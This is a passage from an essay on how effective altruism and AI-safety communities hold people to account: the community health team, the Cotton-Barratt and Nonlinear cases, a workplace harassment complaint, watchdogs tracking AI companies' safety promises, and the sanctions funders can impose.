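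Steve can't defend himself against accusations he hasn't heard. Wise knew this was a problem and said that hearing from the accused sometimes changed her view a great deal. But if she had broken a promise of confidentiality, fewer people would have come to her the next time. As a compromise, she used mild, private sanctions where the evidence was weak. A conference ban on uncertain evidence is easier to justify than a public accusation, although it can still harm someone's career if most jobs in their field come through people they meet there.

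The team seldom used even these powers. Wise summarised 19 cases from roughly the year 2021. The team barred two people from conferences, and moderators removed another from a Facebook group. In most of the other cases the team gave advice, passed on an apology or did nothing.

Most of these complaints concerned personal behaviour rather than disclosure or honesty. In January 2026, the Centre added a rule to its conference code against misrepresenting one's credentials or professional ties. *Minor updates to the EA Global Code of Conduct* (Darnell and Harling, 2026) said that offenders might get a warning or have to leave the event. An advocate could now be penalised for hiding an employer from other guests, but the rule doesn't cover statements to a senator.

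The greatest weakness of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team is that it works for some of the people it may need to judge. Under the policy in the Centre's *What does “community health” mean?*, a team member passes any complaint about a friend, partner or housemate to a colleague. If the complaint concerns the team's superiors or a major funder, the team consults the Centre's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as an outside opinion. The head of the Centre could therefore help decide who examines a complaint about a donor the Centre depends on.

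The policy also doesn't mention other posts that superiors hold. In March 2025, Robinson was both running the Centre and serving as a trustee of Anthropic. A complaint about an Anthropic executive would have put his staff in an awkward position, even though the executive would have been neither their boss nor their funder.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation

In February 2023, TIME published an article about sexual harassment in effective altruism that described one man without naming him. Wise told the boards of Effective Ventures that the man was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a trustee of the British charity who had co-written the essay urging people in the movement to be exceptionally considerate. He resigned on 11 February.

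One of the women had told Wise about him in 2021. Wise spoke to him and alerted some of his colleagues, but didn't tell the full board. She and the man were friends, and as a trustee he helped oversee the charity that employed her.

The charities hired the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to investigate his conduct and the team's response. Effective Ventures' *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health* reported that he had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, and continued after Wise told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case he kept trying to contact someone who had asked him to stop, although he said this finding confused him. The boards concluded that he had caused substantial harm that he should partly have foreseen.

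The boards banned him from the charities' events, jobs and shared offices for two years, starting from his resignation. About half of the ban had already passed when they announced it in early 2024. He also had to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning, and the boards could veto any grant to him from their projects. He said he deeply regretted his actions and would accept the restrictions.

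The boards considered suspending or dismissing members of the community health team but decided their mistakes were not serious enough. They ordered the team to write rules on conflicts of interest and on when to involve the boards. Wise apologised and said she should have asked the women's permission to bring in a colleague. The team now discusses difficult cases together.

The process was fairer than the one in Steve's case. Outside lawyers interviewed Cotton-Barratt and several of the women. The boards let him see a draft of their announcement and didn't link to either side's private testimony. But nobody outside the boards and their legal teams saw the full report, so he couldn't check how the lawyers had weighed the evidence. Some commenters on the announcement thought his conduct had been clumsy, not predatory, and that two years was a long time. Others thought such sympathy would discourage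 women from coming forward.

The boards published far more about this investigation than about the one into FTX, partly because people needed the information to decide how to deal with Cotton-Barratt in future. People deciding whether to trust a leader who had vouched for Bankman-Fried needed similar information.

A later case suggests that the new policies did not fix the problem. Fran (2026), in *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, wrote that a colleague at the Centre had circulated a document containing a sexualised account of a rape she had suffered outside work. Robinson and other senior staff received the document in late 2024 and did nothing to protect her for about nine months. Fran understood that the community health team had tried to help, but the Centre had told it to leave the matter to human resources.

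An outside lawyer found that the document amounted to harassment, but the Centre still expected Fran to share an office with its author. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second investigator found that the document was sexual harassment under British law and that the Centre had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it, though he saw no evidence that managers had recognised the harassment and ignored it. The document's author left after the Centre began a process against him, and Robinson apologised. The Centre also agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which left Fran free to publish her account. She couldn't tell whether her appeal or her plan to write publicly had led to these outcomes.

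### The dispute over Nonlinear

Some investigations begin without any official body. In 2023 Ben Pace, who had managed a shared office for people in effective altruism and AI safety, looked into Nonlinear, a small organisation that helped start AI safety projects. He had heard that former employees were afraid to speak about Nonlinear. He spent 100 to 200 hours investigating. He talked to 10 to 15 people, and also spoke with Nonlinear's co-founders for three hours.

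Pace (2023), *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, described the experiences of two former employees, whom it called Alice and Chloe. They had lived and travelled with the co-founders and depended on them for money. Chloe received $1,000 a month plus living expenses, a package that was supposed to be worth $75,000 a year. Both feared that the co-founders would retaliate if they talked. One co-founder told Pace that she wanted an understanding with employees that neither side would say bad things about the other, which would amount to an unwritten non-disparagement agreement.

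Nonlinear replied that Pace had relied mostly on complaints from two of its 21 employees, who wanted more money and felt isolated. It also said one of the two had accused 28 people of abuse, including most of her previous employers. The co-founders disputed 85 of Pace's claims and published a long response that December.

Pace counted only two employees who had worked with the co-founders in person, both of whom had complained, while the other side counted 21 employees. Suppose that each employee of an ordinary organisation has an independent 5% chance of leaving with a serious grievance. The chance of at least two such grievances among 21 employees is about 28%, so two would not be very surprising. With only two employees, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. But Alice and Chloe lived in the same house and knew each other, so their complaints were not independent, and the true figure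 for the smaller group would be higher.

Pace told readers that he had mainly searched for negative information. He suggested that they imagine the worst credible facts he could have found about a typical organisation and then ask how much worse his findings were. This is good advice but hard to follow, since few people know what a 200-hour search for complaints would turn up about their own employer.

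The fiercest argument was over whether Pace should have delayed publication. Nonlinear asked for another week to supply evidence, and he published without waiting. His defenders thought a delay would give the co-founders time to pressure Alice and Chloe. Critics replied that after months of work, he could have waited another week to avoid mistakes. The critics had the better argument about claims that documents could settle, such as those about pay. Pace could have sent Nonlinear a written list of those claims with a firm deadline, leaving out anything that might put his sources at risk.

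He also had to act as investigator, prosecutor and publisher, and no independent person ruled on the evidence afterwards. Readers had to judge between two very long documents or trust whichever side they already liked. A funder could have hired an employment lawyer, for around a junior employee's annual salary, to examine the pay records and messages and publish a short ruling on the main claims.

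### Trackers, funders and public breaks

AI companies don't answer to the community health team, but outsiders can check whether they keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe AI risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Musk's xAI published only a draft by then and said it would finish the plan within three months. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, pointed out in May 2025 that the deadline had passed, and journalists reported it. xAI published the final version in August.

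Trackers work best on promises that, like this one, set a date and name a document anyone can look for. Trackers can embarrass a company but can't fine it or stop a release. The Future of Life Institute also asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In summer 2025, their highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. Employees and journalists can cite a low grade, but companies can dismiss it because the institute campaigns against them.

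Funders can impose a much stronger sanction, since many safety groups would close without their grants. By July 2023, Open Philanthropy had a channel on its website for reporting misconduct. Funders also asked the community health team for advice. In one case, a grantmaker heard a vague report of misconduct. Wise traced it to its source and found it was less serious than it sounded, which may have saved someone's grant.

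A foundation can end a grant without a hearing or a public explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it was enforcing a rule, punishing a critic or losing interest in the work. Funders could reduce this problem by telling grantees in writing when misconduct was the reason and allowing them to appeal to someone outside the foundation. Funders also have little power over people who don't need their money. Pace reported that Nonlinear had received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $15,000 from Open Philanthropy, but that most of its money came from one co-founder's own fortune.

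People can also publicly cut ties with an organisation or a former ally, as Ngo did when he left Constellation. They don't need permission, but the timing affects how much it achieves. MacAskill condemned Bankman-Fried after FTX had failed, which was too late to warn customers but could still help the movement's reputation. If he had withdrawn his support in 2019, he would have risked losing a rich donor, and people would have had more reason to take his decision seriously.

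### Who escapes punishment

Critics often say that these arrangements punish minor figures and spare major donors and company leaders. Each mechanism depends on people who can be reluctant to act, and each can reach only some people.

| Mechanism | Who monitors | Who judges | Sanction | Who is beyond reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's investigation | Lawyers hired by a board | The board | Dismissal, bans | Anyone the board doesn't employ, fund or host |
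| Charity regulator | Regulator's staff | The regulator | Official warnings, removal of trustees | People who don't run charities |
| Community health team | People who complain | The team, sometimes with the Centre's leaders | Event bans, private warnings | People who don't need the events |
| Public exposé | Whoever investigates | Readers | Lost reputation | People whose supporters don't care |
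| Promise tracker | Watchdog groups | The public | Embarrassment | Companies that promise nothing specific |
| Funder | Grant officers | The foundation | No further grants | Donors and the self-funded |
| Public break | Former allies | Each person alone | Lost support | People who don't need the ally |

Prominent people have also suffered consequences, so the charge is too simple. Cotton-Barratt was a trustee and a well-known researcher. MacAskill and Beckstead lost their seats at Effective Ventures, although nobody found that they had acted improperly. Prominent people also attract more attention from journalists, who would probably not have investigated an unknown student.

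It is much more accurate about donors and companies. Nobody in the movement publicly warned people about Bankman-Fried while he was rich, and none of these bodies is known to have disciplined the head of an AI company. Friendship and money partly explain this, but the penalties are also badly suited to powerful people. A conference ban can take away a student's best chance of a job, but it doesn't stop a billionaire from meeting the same people privately.

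The published cases can't show whether the community health team treats leaders more gently than other people, because its summaries usually leave out the status of the accused. A simple count of sanctions would mislead. Suppose 100 ordinary members and 10 leaders drew complaints, and the team restricted 10 of the members and one of the leaders. It would have treated both groups equally, even though ten of the eleven people restricted were ordinary members. The team could settle the question by publishing, every few years, how many complaints it received about each group and how many led to a restriction.

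The most direct way for a charity to hold a donor to account is to refuse the donor's money. That will soon matter more to the safety groups that hope for money from Anthropic's founders. Those groups could agree now, before their budgets depend on that money, on what conduct would make them turn a donor down, such as lying to a regulator or punishing a whistleblower.
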